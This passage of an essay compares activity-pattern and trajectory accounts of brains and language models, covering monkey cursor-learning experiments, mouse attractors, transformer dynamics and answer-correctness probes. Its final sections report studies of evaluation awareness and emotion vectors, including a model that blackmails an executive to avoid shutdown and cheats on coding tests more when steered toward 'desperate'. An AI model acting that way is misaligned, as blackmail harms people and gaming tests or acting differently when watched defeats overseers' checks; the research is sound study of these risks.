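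Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used this method with two male rhesus macaques, who moved a cursor to one of eight targets. They recorded 85 to 91 units, each being the activity at one electrode. At the start of each day, they found the ten dimensions of state space that best captured how the units rose and fell together, and called these the intrinsic manifold. The first mapping each day relied on patterns within this manifold. They later switched to a new mapping that either used the same ten dimensions differently or required patterns outside them.

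An example with three units shows the difference. Suppose units 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate and unit 3 varies independently, so every usual pattern has the form (x₁, x₂, x₃) = (p, p, q). At first the cursor's speed is x₁ + x₂, or 2p. If the new speed is x₃, the usual patterns still work, because the animal only has to vary q where it used to vary p. If the new speed is x₁ − x₂, every usual pattern gives zero, and the cursor will not move until units 1 and 2 fire at different rates. The real outside-manifold mappings were less extreme and left the monkeys with some control.

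The monkeys generally regained good control of the cursor in 42 sessions with within-manifold mappings, but improved much less in 54 sessions with outside-manifold mappings. When the original mapping returned, they briefly did worse after the within-manifold sessions but not after the outside-manifold ones, a sign that they had learned something in the within-manifold sessions. Sadtler and colleagues had made sure that the two kinds of mapping were equally hard at first, lay at similar angles to the original and required similar changes in single neurons.

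This result favours the study of activity patterns. The ten dimensions describe which patterns occur but not their order, yet they predicted what the monkeys could learn in a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues presume that the underlying circuit sets the limit, but the prediction requires no knowledge of the circuit's dynamics.

Matthew Golub and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at the mappings that monkeys could learn, using data from three animals. *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on their work by Galgali and Mante (2018), explains that the best strategy would have required new patterns, which the monkeys could have produced just by making some existing ones stronger. Instead, over one to two hours, they kept the same repertoire of patterns and used them for different movements. A pattern that had accompanied an attempt to move the cursor left might now accompany an attempt to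 move it up.

Galgali and Mante suggest that the dynamics may be the reason. The brain can reuse old patterns for new goals by starting the motor cortex from a different state, whereas producing new patterns would require changing its recurrent dynamics, which is probably harder to learn. But a fixed repertoire again concerns which patterns are available, so this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

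### The same patterns in another order

Running a familiar sequence backwards does separate them, because the reversed sequence contains exactly the same patterns. A system with two variables shows how dynamics can allow every pattern and still prevent some orders. Let u be an input that reaches only a:

da/dt = −b + u

db/dt = a

Without input, the state circles anticlockwise around (0, 0). Suitable inputs can bring it to any point in the plane, so every pattern is reachable. But no input can make it go around the circle clockwise, because that would require b to fall where a is positive, and the second equation makes b rise there whatever the input is. If inputs could also act on b, they could reverse the motion. Following the natural flow would still take no input, but reversing it at the same speed would take an input twice as strong as the flow, half to cancel it and half to move the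 state clockwise.

Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues (2025) tested whether rhesus monkeys could change the sequences of their own neural activity. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), the monkeys received real-time feedback of this activity through a cursor, and the researchers prompted them to move it along the activity's natural path, backwards or sideways. Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, reports that the monkeys could not change the sequences, even though they could see what was required and were offered a reward. Byron Yu, who led the work with Aaron Batista, described the sequences as "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

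This is good evidence that dynamics predict something that the set of patterns does not. The monkeys already produced the patterns in the natural sequence, so a list of those patterns would give no reason to expect the monkeys to fail. Orsborn's (2025) commentary, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, suggests that the dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. Batista calls the experiment a direct causal test of the theory. But the researchers manipulated the monkeys' task rather than their neural circuits, so the experiment does not show which part of the brain imposes the limit.

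The order in which patterns occur is also useful to someone who only wants to decode movements. Perkins and colleagues (2023) built a decoder, MINT, on the assumption that activity follows a limited set of trajectories and leaves most of state space empty. MINT did better than flexible machine-learning methods in 37 of 42 comparisons.

### Practice, motivation and inputs

Monkeys may fail to produce some activity because they need more practice, rather than because their dynamics are fixed. Sadtler and colleagues expected that several days of training might help with outside-manifold mappings, and *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* notes that animals can learn even randomly constructed mappings in a few weeks. An experiment that lasts one afternoon is therefore weak evidence about what a motor cortex can eventually do.

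The monkeys may also have lacked motivation. Galgali and Mante accept that nobody can completely rule this out for Golub and colleagues' experiment. But they point out that the monkeys found the ways of reusing the old patterns that moved the cursor most accurately, which seems unlikely if they were not trying. Hennig and colleagues (2021) raise the related possibility that fluctuations in an animal's internal state unavoidably make some goals harder than others. The reward in the reversal experiment makes poor motivation less likely, but an animal that keeps failing gets little reward and may stop trying.

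Inputs are harder to rule out, because a monkey could learn a new mapping by changing the signals that its motor cortex receives from other areas. *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* develops this idea under the name "re-aiming". If the activity for a leftward reach now moves the cursor up, the monkey learns to intend a leftward reach whenever it wants the cursor to go up. In the paper's model, the motor cortex is a randomly connected network whose connections never change, and learning changes only its incoming commands. Two command variables were enough to find good solutions for within-manifold mappings but not for outside-manifold ones. The monkeys' difficulties might therefore come from the narrow range of commands they can send to the motor cortex.

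The same doubt applies to the reversal experiment. In the two-variable system, the reversal was impossible because the input reached only one variable. Someone who favours dynamics can reasonably count inputs as part of the update rule, so that a limit on inputs is also a limit on the dynamics. The limit then belongs to the motor cortex together with the areas that drive it, and researchers cannot tell from recordings of the motor cortex alone how much each contributes.

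### Mappings that are easy to steer

Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys learned some within-manifold mappings much better than others, and the geometry of the mappings did not explain why. In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) propose that controllability, which is how easily inputs can push activity in a given direction, explains the difference. Suppose two mappings both use familiar patterns, but one moves the cursor according to a in the two-variable system and the other according to b. If the state starts at (0, 0), a constant input of 1 changes a by about 0.1 in the first tenth of a time unit but changes b by only about 0.005, because the input affects b only through a. The mapping that uses a is therefore much easier to control.

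Their evidence comes entirely from simulation. They trained recurrent networks to move a cursor to eight targets, with continuous feedback about its distance from the target, then switched to 170 within-manifold and 135 outside-manifold mappings. The networks had 200 trials to adapt by changing only their input weights. In the median case, they closed 90% of the gap to perfect performance with a within-manifold mapping and 40% with an outside-manifold one.

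Gurnani and colleagues then tried to predict how quickly a network would learn each mapping from its controllability and the amount by which learning had changed the feedback-driven part of the dynamics. These two measures explained 52% of the variation in learning speed, while the best set of geometric measures explained 26%. Much of the variation explained reflects the average difference between the two kinds of mapping. Among mappings of the same kind, the dynamical measures explained 19% of the variation in learning speed and 30% of the variation in how much performance improved, while the geometric measures did not help. The dynamical measures therefore have a real but modest advantage. However, the change in the feedback-driven dynamics can be measured only after learning, so it can't be used to forecast which mappings will be hard.

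The simulations also suggest that the monkeys learned mainly by changing inputs. When the recurrent weights could change, the networks learned both kinds of mapping almost perfectly, unlike the monkeys, and their activity changed more than the monkeys' did. By one measure, these networks kept 78% of their variance within the original manifold, compared with 94% when only the inputs changed and 90% in the monkeys. When a separate controller sent the network 12 feedback signals instead of four, even outside-manifold mappings became learnable. In these networks, the recurrent dynamics and the range of inputs therefore limited fast learning together. Gurnani and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether dynamics measured in an animal's brain predict what it will learn.

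### Pushing a line attractor in a mouse

Researchers can avoid the problems of practice and motivation by stimulating neurons directly, because the animal then has nothing to learn. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) found signs of a line attractor in male mice. The state's position along the line rose and fell with the intensity of the mouse's aggression. But this slow activity might also come from another brain area, just as unrecorded neurons can make a feedforward chain look like an attractor. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility by stimulating neurons to shift the activity.

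Vinograd and colleagues could image and stimulate chosen neurons only in a mouse whose head was fixed, and a head-fixed mouse cannot fight, so they had it watch another mouse attack an intruder. Earlier recordings from freely moving mice had shown that watching and fighting produce similar slow activity in largely the same neurons. The researchers fitted a dynamical model to the activity and used it to choose two groups of five neurons. One group contributed strongly to movement along the line, and the other to movement at right angles to it, where activity changed faster. They then removed the other mice and used light to activate one group or the other for two seconds at a time, at 20-second intervals.

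In eight mice, pushes along the line added up. Activity decayed slowly after each push but stayed above its starting level, and the total stopped growing after the third push. In seven mice, pushes off the line faded before the next one arrived. When the researchers first moved the state along the line and then pushed it sideways, it returned to its new position on the line. Stimulating random neurons outside both groups did not move the state in either direction. Activity also built up in neurons the light had not targeted, so the buildup was not just an after-effect in the stimulated cells.

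The fitted dynamics had predicted which pushes would last. A readout that correctly labelled every pattern would not, by itself, have predicted this. Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single neurons to link this persistence to the circuit. In eight mice, the strength of the connections among neurons that contributed to the line explained 87% of the variation in how slowly activity along it decayed.

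There is less evidence for the title's claim that the attractor encodes an affective state. The stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour. This is not strong evidence against the claim, because a mouse with its head fixed and no opponent has little opportunity to act aggressively. But Harding's second test remains unmet, because nobody has shown here that the mouse uses the state. The researchers also needed to know what the mice were watching to connect the attractor with aggression, since they could not have found that connection from the model's equations alone.

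### The equivalent test in an artificial network

In an artificial network, a new readout of the hidden activity can replace a new cursor mapping. The researcher would freeze the weights, change only the inputs, and test whether any input produces the activity that the new readout requires. To separate the effect of dynamics from that of patterns, the researcher would compare readouts that use equally common patterns but differ in controllability, or try to make the network produce a familiar trajectory in reverse. Gurnani and colleagues ran the first kind of test in simulation, using small recurrent networks that they designed as models of the motor cortex.

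Some of the alternative explanations are easier to exclude in an artificial network. A program can search for suitable inputs directly, so the outcome doesn't depend on an animal's willingness to keep trying, although the search may miss a solution. Researchers can also unfreeze the weights, as Gurnani and colleagues did, to distinguish limits on what the network can do with its weights fixed from limits on what it could learn with further training.

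Reversing a transformer's path through its layers would be a poor test, because any failure would result from the fixed order of the layers, not from what the model had learned. The path over tokens is more suitable, since the researcher can vary the prompt as the input. Even there, a reversed trajectory would be hard to interpret, because one layer's activation vectors could retrace their path while the model's full state kept growing.

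## Language models: reading states against reading trajectories

Before studying a language model through its trajectories, researchers have to ask whether it has dynamics at all. Fernando and Guitchounts, who apply methods from neuroscience to transformers, concede that these models lack the inherent dynamics over time of recurrent networks.

An example with a one-number state shows why it matters that each layer has its own weights. Suppose a network repeats the rule x′ = x/2 + 4. Starting from 0, it goes through 4, 6 and 7. Starting from 16, it goes through 12, 10 and 9. Both runs approach 8, which is an attractor. Now suppose that three layers apply x/2 + 4, then x/2, then x/2 + 1. The runs go through 4, 2 and 2 and through 12, 6 and 4. The gap between them still shrinks from 16 to 2, but there is no single state that all three layers pull the runs toward. Vectors for two prompts that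 grow more alike from layer to layer are therefore not enough to show that a model has an attractor.

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, redefine a basin as a set of states that the remaining layers all turn into the same output. In a GPT-style model, they stopped attention from bringing in information from other tokens, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through the last. The later they started, the less the model's predictions generally changed, and tokens in the same prompt differed in how far through the layers they depended on attention. This is useful, but starting later also affects fewer layers, so one would expect somewhat smaller changes anyway. The word "basin" adds little, because a state belongs to a basin by definition if the output stays the same.

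Generating text is closer to true recurrence because the model uses the same weights at every step, but only the chosen token feeds back into it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which many of these studies use, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, while a choice among about 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits. The model also stores internal vectors from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text. Jaca and colleagues compare language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of their past as well as on the present.

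Some newer models do apply the same layers over and over, such as one by Geiping and colleagues (cited in Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025). Each pass through the layers acts as a time step, so one can look for fixed points as in any recurrent network. Darlow and colleagues' own design, the Continuous Thought Machine, differs more from the transformer. It updates its neurons over a series of internal ticks, even when its input is a single still picture, and each neuron has its own weights for processing the recent history of its incoming signals. The model then computes how closely the activity of pairs of neurons has moved together over the ticks and bases its output on this synchronisation.

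The simplest version multiplies two neurons' values at each tick and adds up the products. Two neurons with the histories (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) score 2, while two with the histories (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) score 1, even though both pairs end on the same values. The activity pattern at the last tick therefore doesn't determine the output. One could still call the list of synchronisation scores a state and interpret that, but computing it requires activity from more than one tick.

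### What dynamical studies of ordinary models found

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B. Individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call units, kept similar values from layer to layer. This follows partly from the architecture, since each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it. When they plotted each unit's value against its rate of change, the curve circled about 11 times on average. But any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the curve moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. The circles may therefore reflect little more than how often the units rose and fell. Lebedev and colleagues made a similar argument about rotations in the motor cortex.

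In another experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether a displaced state returns to the model's usual path, as it should if that path attracts nearby states. They moved the state to various points in the plane of its first two principal components. States displaced in the middle layers drifted back towards the usual path, while states displaced at the start or near the end often finished far from it. Recordings of undisturbed runs could not have shown this. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used one prompt and each displaced state kept only two of 4,096 dimensions of variation. Fernando and Guitchounts accept that the model might respond differently to subtler changes.

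Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, then measured how small disturbances travel through three models. They calculated each layer's Jacobian and multiplied the Jacobians together, which gives the effect of a disturbance at one layer on the final state. To count how many directions matter, they used the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

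where p_i is direction i's share of the total squared amplification. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. For another model, OLMo 3 7B, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training produces most of this funnelling.

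Much of the funnelling comes from directions that feed into one another. The system a′ = 0.5a + b, b′ = 0.25b has an effective rank of about 1.05, because most disturbances end up mainly in a. Removing b from the equation for a raises the effective rank to 1.65, even though a and b still shrink by factors of 0.5 and 0.25. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the corresponding terms from Llama's Jacobians, the effective rank rose from about 7 to 45.

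This analysis predicts that a push along one of the few amplified directions will change the final state far more than an equally large push in another direction. Someone who had only collected states wouldn't know which directions are amplified. The analysis also suggests that a probe could decode a property from directions that barely affect the final state. However, the prediction covers only small disturbances, and the removal experiment changed only the linear approximations, not the running model.

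The dynamical vocabulary contributes less in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026). Chytas and Singh noticed that prompts about the same fictional world have similar vectors at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B even when they share almost no keywords. They hypothesize that the layers act like a repeated contraction, a map that brings states closer together and so pulls them towards an attractor for the concept. They fit a map of the form V → MV + t to each concept and apply it several times.

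A contraction has only one fixed point, so a single map can't make prompts about Harry Potter and Star Wars converge to different points. Chytas and Singh therefore need a separate map for each concept, whereas the model applies the same layers to every prompt. A map is also easy to fit well wherever prompts cluster, because setting M = 0 sends every state straight to t.

In Chytas and Singh's applications, the attractor is the average hidden state of a concept's prompts at one layer. To stop a model from answering questions about certain authors, they compare its state with the stored average and block the answer if the two are similar enough. The method required no training, and on the hardest version of a standard test it caught over 90% of the relevant questions with little loss of performance on others. When they converted the averages into words, they got "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter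 and "Auckland" for The Lord of the Rings, which was filmed in New Zealand. These are good results for reading activity patterns, and they do not depend on how the states arose.

### Chaos in generated text

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos from token to token in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made tiny random changes to a prompt's vectors and had the model write out its reasoning, always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of cases, the changed and unchanged runs at first produced identical text, and the difference between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then a single token differed, and the runs separated quickly.

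If the two most probable tokens have scores of 2.000 and 1.999, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text. In a strictly chaotic system, even the smallest differences grow exponentially. Exponential curves fitted these runs poorly, and in a run of fixed length a small enough change would not alter any token. Jaca and colleagues accept that they can't reliably estimate the usual measure of chaos, so they count the tokens before the first difference. They also estimated the dimension of the trajectories, using the same kind of pair counting as Skarda and Freeman, but treat the result only as a rough indicator.

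The most informative experiment limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt. With long windows, they diverged consistently, but later than with very short ones. One would not guess this pattern from a collection of states, but explaining it doesn't require the concept of chaos either, since it follows from how attention carries a difference forward.

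Other studies summarise a whole run in a few numbers. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* borrows two measures from research on brain recordings, one for how long correlations last and one for how much synchrony varies. In GPT-2-medium, an index combining them was higher when prompts called for structured reasoning than when the model repeated a phrase or chose its words very randomly. The index distinguishes kinds of processing but doesn't identify what the model is reasoning about.

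In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured the cosine similarity between successive steps of the last-layer state as models reasoned about law, science, code and mathematics. It was about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes, which Anderson interprets as a universal oscillation. But unrelated states would also appear to oscillate, with a similarity of about −0.5, because the state x₂ appears with opposite signs in the successive steps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂.

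Anderson also trained a network to predict the final state of a legal reasoning run from its initial state and first step. Another small network then got the right answer from the predicted state in 63.6% of new cases, ten percentage points better than simpler methods. This result from a study of trajectories partly supports reading states, because it suggests that the early states contained much of the information about the outcome.

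### Judging answers from displacements

In the most direct comparison of the two approaches, researchers use either states or displacements to tell right answers from wrong ones. The idea comes partly from Zhou and colleagues (2025), who reported that a model's position in state space tracks the topic of an argument, while its velocity, the step from one position to the next, tracks the logic. They divided each passage of reasoning into parts, averaged the last layer's vectors over each part, and treated the averages as a path.

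Suppose a deduction about cats passes through (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 3), and the same deduction about contracts passes through (50, 0), (50, 1) and (50, 3). The two paths are far apart, but both have the steps (0, 1) and (0, 2). The topic disappears from the steps partly because subtraction cancels whatever stays constant. The substantive claim is that the remaining steps depend on the logic, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on deductions they had constructed for the purpose.

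Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, applied the idea to ordinary benchmarks and to the path through the layers. They ran a model on each question with one candidate answer attached and recorded the displacement for every token and layer. Simple measures, such as the length of the steps or the sharpness of the turns, worked on only some benchmarks, so they trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, to process all the displacements in order and estimate the probability that the answer was right.

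This reader was trained on one benchmark at a time and tested on eight others. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat a linear probe on the middle layer by an average of 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points on the unseen benchmarks, depending on which of eight benchmarks it was trained on.

Subtraction is only one possible reason for this lead, because the LSTM also read every layer, while the probe read one. Damirchi and colleagues ran further comparisons that help separate the reasons. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on unseen benchmarks for three choices of training benchmark.

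| What the reader received | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at one layer (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Displacements at one layer | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| Displacements of the last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| All displacements, without their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All states, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

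Displacements at a single layer worked no better than the probe. Reading many layers helped, and so did keeping their order, although the network that ignored the order was also of a different kind. Using displacements instead of plain states had mixed effects. The LSTM did better with plain states after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well with either after ARC-Easy, and much worse with plain states after OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that OpenBookQA prompts contain a passage of facts whose wording caused errors when the LSTM used plain states. In a separate test on toxic text from an unfamiliar dataset, displacements did slightly better than plain states in three of four models.

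In principle, the two kinds of trajectory contain almost the same information. For any token,

h_ℓ = h_0 + d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(ℓ−1)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream before layer ℓ and d_ℓ is the displacement at that layer. A reader with all the displacements therefore lacks only the starting vector h_0, which the model looks up for each token before it has processed any context. Subtraction mainly changes what is easy for a small network to find.

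Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, provide some further evidence that order is useful. They fitted a linear rule that predicts each token's vector from the previous one, then used the rule's main patterns to rank the words that had influenced a model's classification of a text. Their rankings agreed with those of another model, GPT-4.1, better than did rankings from the same vectors' principal components, which ignore order. But GPT-4.1's rankings show which words seem important to a reader, and the classifying model may have relied on other words.

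### Putting part of the state back

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) shows that subtraction also has a drawback. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, versus 62.2% for Damirchi and colleagues' displacement reader. On seven unseen benchmarks, the probe's lead shrank to 0.9 points.

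ARC-Challenge was an unusually good case for the probe. On four of the six training benchmarks, the displacement reader beat the probe even on new questions from the same benchmark. A reader gets credit for a question here only if it ranks the right answer above every wrong one. The same displacement method scored 82.2% on ARC-Challenge in Damirchi and colleagues' study, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

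A vector in the middle of the network still holds a lot of information about the wording of the text. If that information stays the same from one layer to the next, subtracting the two vectors cancels it, and the reader can't rely on phrases that happen to accompany right answers in one benchmark. But subtraction can also cancel useful context. Suppose one coordinate is positive when a passage supports a statement and negative when it contradicts the statement. One layer might move it from 1 to 2 in one prompt and from −1 to 0 in another. The displacement is +1 in both, but the coordinate ends up indicating stronger support in the first prompt and neither support nor contradiction in the second.

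The researchers measured how much information about an answer's wording each reader retained by trying to predict the wording from the probe's input state and from the displacement reader's internal summary. The state explained 8.6% of the variation in wording, and the summary explained 0.7%. Some of this difference probably comes from compression, since the summary has 256 numbers, which training had selected for judging answers, whereas the probe receives the full vector of 4,096.

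Their own detector has three parts, and a small network combines their outputs into one score for each candidate answer:

- The motion part is the displacement reader, which covers every token and layer.
- The region part looks at the answer's last token at six layers. It scales each vector to length 1, combines them, and replaces the result with the nearest of 128 learned entries, so it keeps only a rough location.
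- The direction part uses the same six layers for every token of the answer. It also discards the length of the vectors but keeps a compressed record of where each one points.

The detector did better on unseen reasoning benchmarks than either of the other readers, whichever benchmark it was trained on. These are the average accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Training benchmark | Probe | Displacements | Three-part detector |
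|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

The detector scored up to 12 percentage points higher than displacements alone and up to 21 higher than the probe. Its size does not explain the gain, because a displacement reader with five times as many parameters still scored about ten points lower. On two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector beat the better of the other two readers by 8 to 14 points. But displacements alone only matched the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and scored 2.5 points below it on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

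The researchers also tested the detector on four collections of factual errors without further training, and it again beat the other two readers. On three of the four, however, it did worse than simply choosing the answer the language model rated most probable. For errors in news text, this method scored 72.3% and the detector 58.2%.

To measure how much each part contributed, the researchers trained a version in which each part made its own prediction. On ARC-Challenge, the direction part alone scored 73.2% and the motion part 59.4%, while all three parts together scored 75.1%. On reasoning questions, therefore, most of the improvement over displacements came from reading states, but at several depths and in a restricted form. The motion part was the best single part on VitaminC, where the task is to check claims against evidence.

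*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests another reason why a single probe may fail. It reports that the signal for whether a line of reasoning leads to the truth is mixed up with the kind of reasoning, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. The direction that separates good steps from bad ones may then differ between regions of state space, so interpreting it would require knowing the region.

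### Whether better detection identifies a cause

These detectors are correlational readouts, so they address only the first of Harding's tests, which is whether the activity carries the information. Neither study altered the language model's activity to see whether its answers changed, and Damirchi and colleagues leave such tests to future work. In both studies, the model was also reading answers supplied by others, and a signal that appears when a model reads a wrong answer may play no part when it works out its own answer.

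Higher accuracy can't show whether states or displacements cause the answer. Within one pass through a transformer, each layer receives only the tokens' current vectors, not their displacements, and those vectors together with the remaining weights determine the rest of the pass. Adding a vector v to a displacement also adds v to the next state, which is the same operation as steering. A displacement can therefore affect the answer only through the states it produces.

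This limits what a displacement reader's success can show. The reader may do well because the signal is easier to find in displacements, or because earlier layers held information that later ones lost, and neither would mean that the path has an influence of its own. A single state is still not a sufficient explanation, because its effect depends on the layers that follow.

History can matter more from one token to the next. Two runs could have the same vectors for the newest token and still continue differently, because the model also attends to earlier tokens. Researchers could test this by copying the newest token's vectors from one run into another and seeing which run's text the model continues. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) combines a study of trajectories in arithmetic reasoning with interventions while the model runs, so experiments of this general kind are feasible.

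## What is at stake in naming an internal state

Copying one token's vectors between runs could show how much a model's next output depends on its present state, but not what to call that state. Researchers and companies report that a model is distressed, believes a statement or knows that someone is testing it, often because activity is high along some direction in the residual stream. Each of these words implies more than a measurement at one token shows. Someone who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while thinking about something else, and a person's distress usually lasts longer than it takes to say half a sentence.

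A probe meant to detect a model's beliefs can easily end up detecting truth instead. The correctness readouts in the previous section worked on unfamiliar benchmarks, so they detect something fairly general about right answers, but a model's beliefs can be wrong. If a model consistently takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a perfect belief detector would mark "Sydney is the capital" as true, while a perfect truth detector would mark it as false. A probe trained on factually correct labels is therefore penalized each time its output matches one of the model's false beliefs.

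It may also be unclear whose belief a pattern concerns, because a model can represent what a character believes without holding that belief itself. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who decoded the status of beliefs from a model's activations. Altering those activations changed the model's performance on tests of reasoning about other minds.

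### Knowing that a test is under way

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness of tests in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each of 16 pairs of prompts, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences between the paired activation vectors to get a direction at each layer, then used these directions to tell ordinary conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. At each model's best layer, the benchmark question scored as more test-like than the conversation in over 70% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

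The models rarely mentioned tests. A judge model rated what they wrote from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The readout was poor at predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Its rank correlation with the judge's ratings stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models its best result was worse than a random direction's. The correlations were low partly because so few answers scored above 0. If 6% of answers do, even a perfect readout can reach a correlation of only about 0.4 across single answers.

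Steering had a clearer effect. When Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the residual stream in four of the models, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This shows that the direction can affect what a model writes about tests. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents the model's knowledge that it is being tested, because the direction came from prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, and adding it may only make the model more likely to mention evaluators. The steered prompts were also benchmark questions, so a model that said it was in a test was right. A stronger experiment would add the direction during an ordinary conversation and check whether the model wrongly treated the conversation as a test.

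The label may also be too strong for small models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details such as made-up names. In the larger models, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or memory of known benchmarks. The models' stated reasons may differ from the real ones. But rewriting the prompts to remove formatting cues and artificial details changed 46.5% of the smallest model's classifications (Gemma 3 1B), while steering changed 17.5%. For Phi-3 Medium, the figures were 48% and 41%.

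People also recognise exams by their format, so a superficial cue doesn't rule out recognition. A more useful check is to give the model a question that looks like an exam question but isn't meant to test it, such as a multiple-choice question a student pastes in from their homework. If the pattern is just as active then, "exam format" would be a better name for it than "knows that someone is testing it".

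The best-known claim of this kind concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic used mechanistic interpretability in its safety assessment for the first time. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model mention tests much less often and sometimes made it misbehave more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that Anthropic steered the model with directions from contrasting prompts that described a scenario as fictional or real. The change in behaviour is better evidence than the change in what the model mentioned, because it suggests that the features affected how the model treated the situation. But a model could suspect that a scenario is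 fictional without inferring that anyone is testing it.

Later reports vary in how much they claim. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", a more careful word than "know", with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used a stricter standard, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires the readouts to connect the state to "a concrete choice or action". For test awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that score. cheema objects that the report gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The link between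 the state and the choice also depends on a judge's interpretation, which is weaker evidence than altering the pattern and watching the choice change.

### A pattern for desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words without using the word itself. They averaged the activation vectors for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to the situation described as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers.

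They then gave the model a scenario in which it was about to be shut down and knew an executive's secret. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation vector, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of tests to blackmail the executive.

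In another experiment, the model had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it. In one example with steering towards "desperate", the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

These results support a label as specific as "desperate". Steering towards either "sad" or "happy" made blackmail less common, so neither a general disturbance nor negative emotion in general explains the effect of "desperate". "The model is distressed" is also a poor summary, because distress includes sadness.

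It is also unclear whose desperation a "desperate" vector represents, because the same emotion vectors are active for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but none reserved for the assistant. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

### What would be enough for each position

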